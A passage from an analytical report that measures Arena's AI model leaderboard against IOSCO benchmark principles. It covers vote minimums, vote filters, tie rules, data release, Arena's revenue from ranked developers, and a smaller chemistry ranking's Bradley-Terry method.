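IOSCO also asks administrators to compare the size of the underlying market with the volume of trading that depends on the benchmark. Polymarket's monthly contracts on the best AI model had a volume of $4.2 million in October 2026. A few weeks later, the top-ranked text model had 4,273 votes, or about one vote for every $1,000 of trading.

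IOSCO asks benchmark administrators to disclose conflicts of interest, separate staff where appropriate, and avoid rewarding employees for particular benchmark values. If the administrator's other business creates a conflict, an independent group that represents different interests should oversee the benchmark. Larger conflicts may also call for an outside auditor. Administrators should keep their data and records of their decisions for five years.

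IOSCO's rules for banks that submit data cover identity checks, training and internal review, which an open voting site can't demand from casual visitors. Some respondents to IOSCO's consultation warned that strict rules would drive submitters away and make benchmarks less representative. A ranking site faces the same risk. It could still forbid votes by people who have bet on the result or work for a ranked developer, but it would have trouble enforcing the rule.

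### Arena's policy

Arena's current policy and changelog meet some of these conditions:

| Condition | Arena's published rules and practice | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum votes | At least 1,000 before listing, but fewer in categories | Partly |
| Minimum voters | None stated | No |
| Minimum margin in votes | None stated | No |
| Tied ranks | A unique rank for each model, with a rank spread beside it | Partly |
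| Waiting period | A "preliminary" label on some new models, with no fixed length | Partly |
| Pause before bets settle | None stated | No |
| Records of removed votes | Approximate shares for two filters, none for abnormal voters | Partly |
| Outside tests | Public code and a fraction of the data | Partly |
| Conflicts of interest | No mention of income in the policy | No |

The minimum was once higher for models tested before release. Arena wrote in its 2025 reply to critics that it had waited for 2,000 votes before listing them. The current minimum of 1,000 may have exceptions. One model had 595 votes in the table that excludes ties. It would need 405 ties to reach 1,000, or 41% of its votes, but only about a quarter of the votes on the top models are ties. The model may have met the minimum when it entered the table, and filters may have removed some of its votes later.

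The policy doesn't mention vote filters, but Arena describes several in its changelog. One limits the number of votes on the most frequently repeated prompts and removes about 10% of all votes. Another removes conversations in which a visitor tries to find out which model is answering, along with related conversations. Fewer than 4% of votes are labeled as involving such attempts. Arena also has a filter against abnormal voters, but the changelog doesn't give its method or the number of votes it removes.

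Arena counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. In the mid-November table, the first model's spread ends at 3 and the fourth's begins at 3, so they count as tied even though the first model's whole interval is above the fourth's. Comparing each pair of models directly avoids this problem.

Arena's spreads are also more conservative than a direct test of sampling error, because they require that two models' intervals not overlap. Two models with intervals of ±6 must be 12 points apart, compared with 8.5 in a direct test. The extra 3.5 points happen to cover a false share of 0.5%, but this protection shrinks as votes accumulate and intervals narrow. With intervals of ±2, the extra is only 1.2 points, which covers a false share of less than 0.2%.

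Arena's commitments on releasing votes have changed twice. In 2024 LMSYS committed to sharing 20% of its vote data periodically. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena committed to sharing all votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, with the names of unlisted models hidden. Under the policy that has since replaced it, Arena commits only to releasing "a fraction of the data", though it still says anyone can use that data to audit the leaderboard. An outsider can use a fraction of the votes to check the method, but not to reproduce the published ratings or calculate their margins.

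The current policy also allows up to 80% of battles to include an unreleased model. Since August 2025, Arena's vote totals have included battles with models not listed in the table, because these battles help estimate the listed models' ratings. A full audit would need those votes too, even if the site hid the models' names.

### Income from the companies on the table

Arena sells AI developers and other businesses detailed evaluations based on its users' feedback. Constantin reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) that this service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. In October, Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). The investors included the venture arms of Salesforce and Dell.

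In its funding announcement, Arena said AI needs a neutral third-party evaluator and presented itself as one. There is no evidence that paying customers receive better ranks. But Arena decides which models enter, how often they appear and which votes count, and some of those models' developers may be its customers. Its policy doesn't explain how it keeps sales separate from these decisions. By IOSCO's standards, Arena should disclose this conflict of interest and have independent oversight.

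Arena could publicly name the ranked developers that buy its evaluations and bar sales staff from decisions about the rankings. An outside auditor could check whether the site treats these customers differently from other developers, for example by comparing the share of votes its filters remove for each group. Arena would have to explain any difference, but a difference would not prove favouritism, since popular models may attract more false votes.

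Yupp, the ranking site that paid its voters, had a similar conflict. It also sold evaluations to AI laboratories, according to IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026). It attracted more than 1.3 million users and some paying laboratories, but closed because demand was too low.

### A smaller ranking

Chemistry Arena ranks AI models by votes on chemistry questions. Its *Methodology* describes anonymous comparisons and a Bradley-Terry fit. The fit stops when the strength estimates stabilise to within 0.0001, or after 200 rounds.

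That explains how votes become ratings, as the condition requires, but it doesn't replace a minimum number of votes. The stopping rule concerns the precision of the calculation, which can be as high with 30 votes as with 30,000. The site also describes its anonymous comparisons as "Bias-Free", but hiding the names doesn't stop people from recognising a model or choosing prompts that suit it.

Before publishing ratings for a very small ranking, the operator should also check that, however the models are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. If a model has won every battle, no finite score fits best, because a higher score always makes its record more probable. Its estimated score can keep rising until the calculation stops, so the published rating may depend on the stopping rule. The same happens when one group of models has won every battle against the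 rest.
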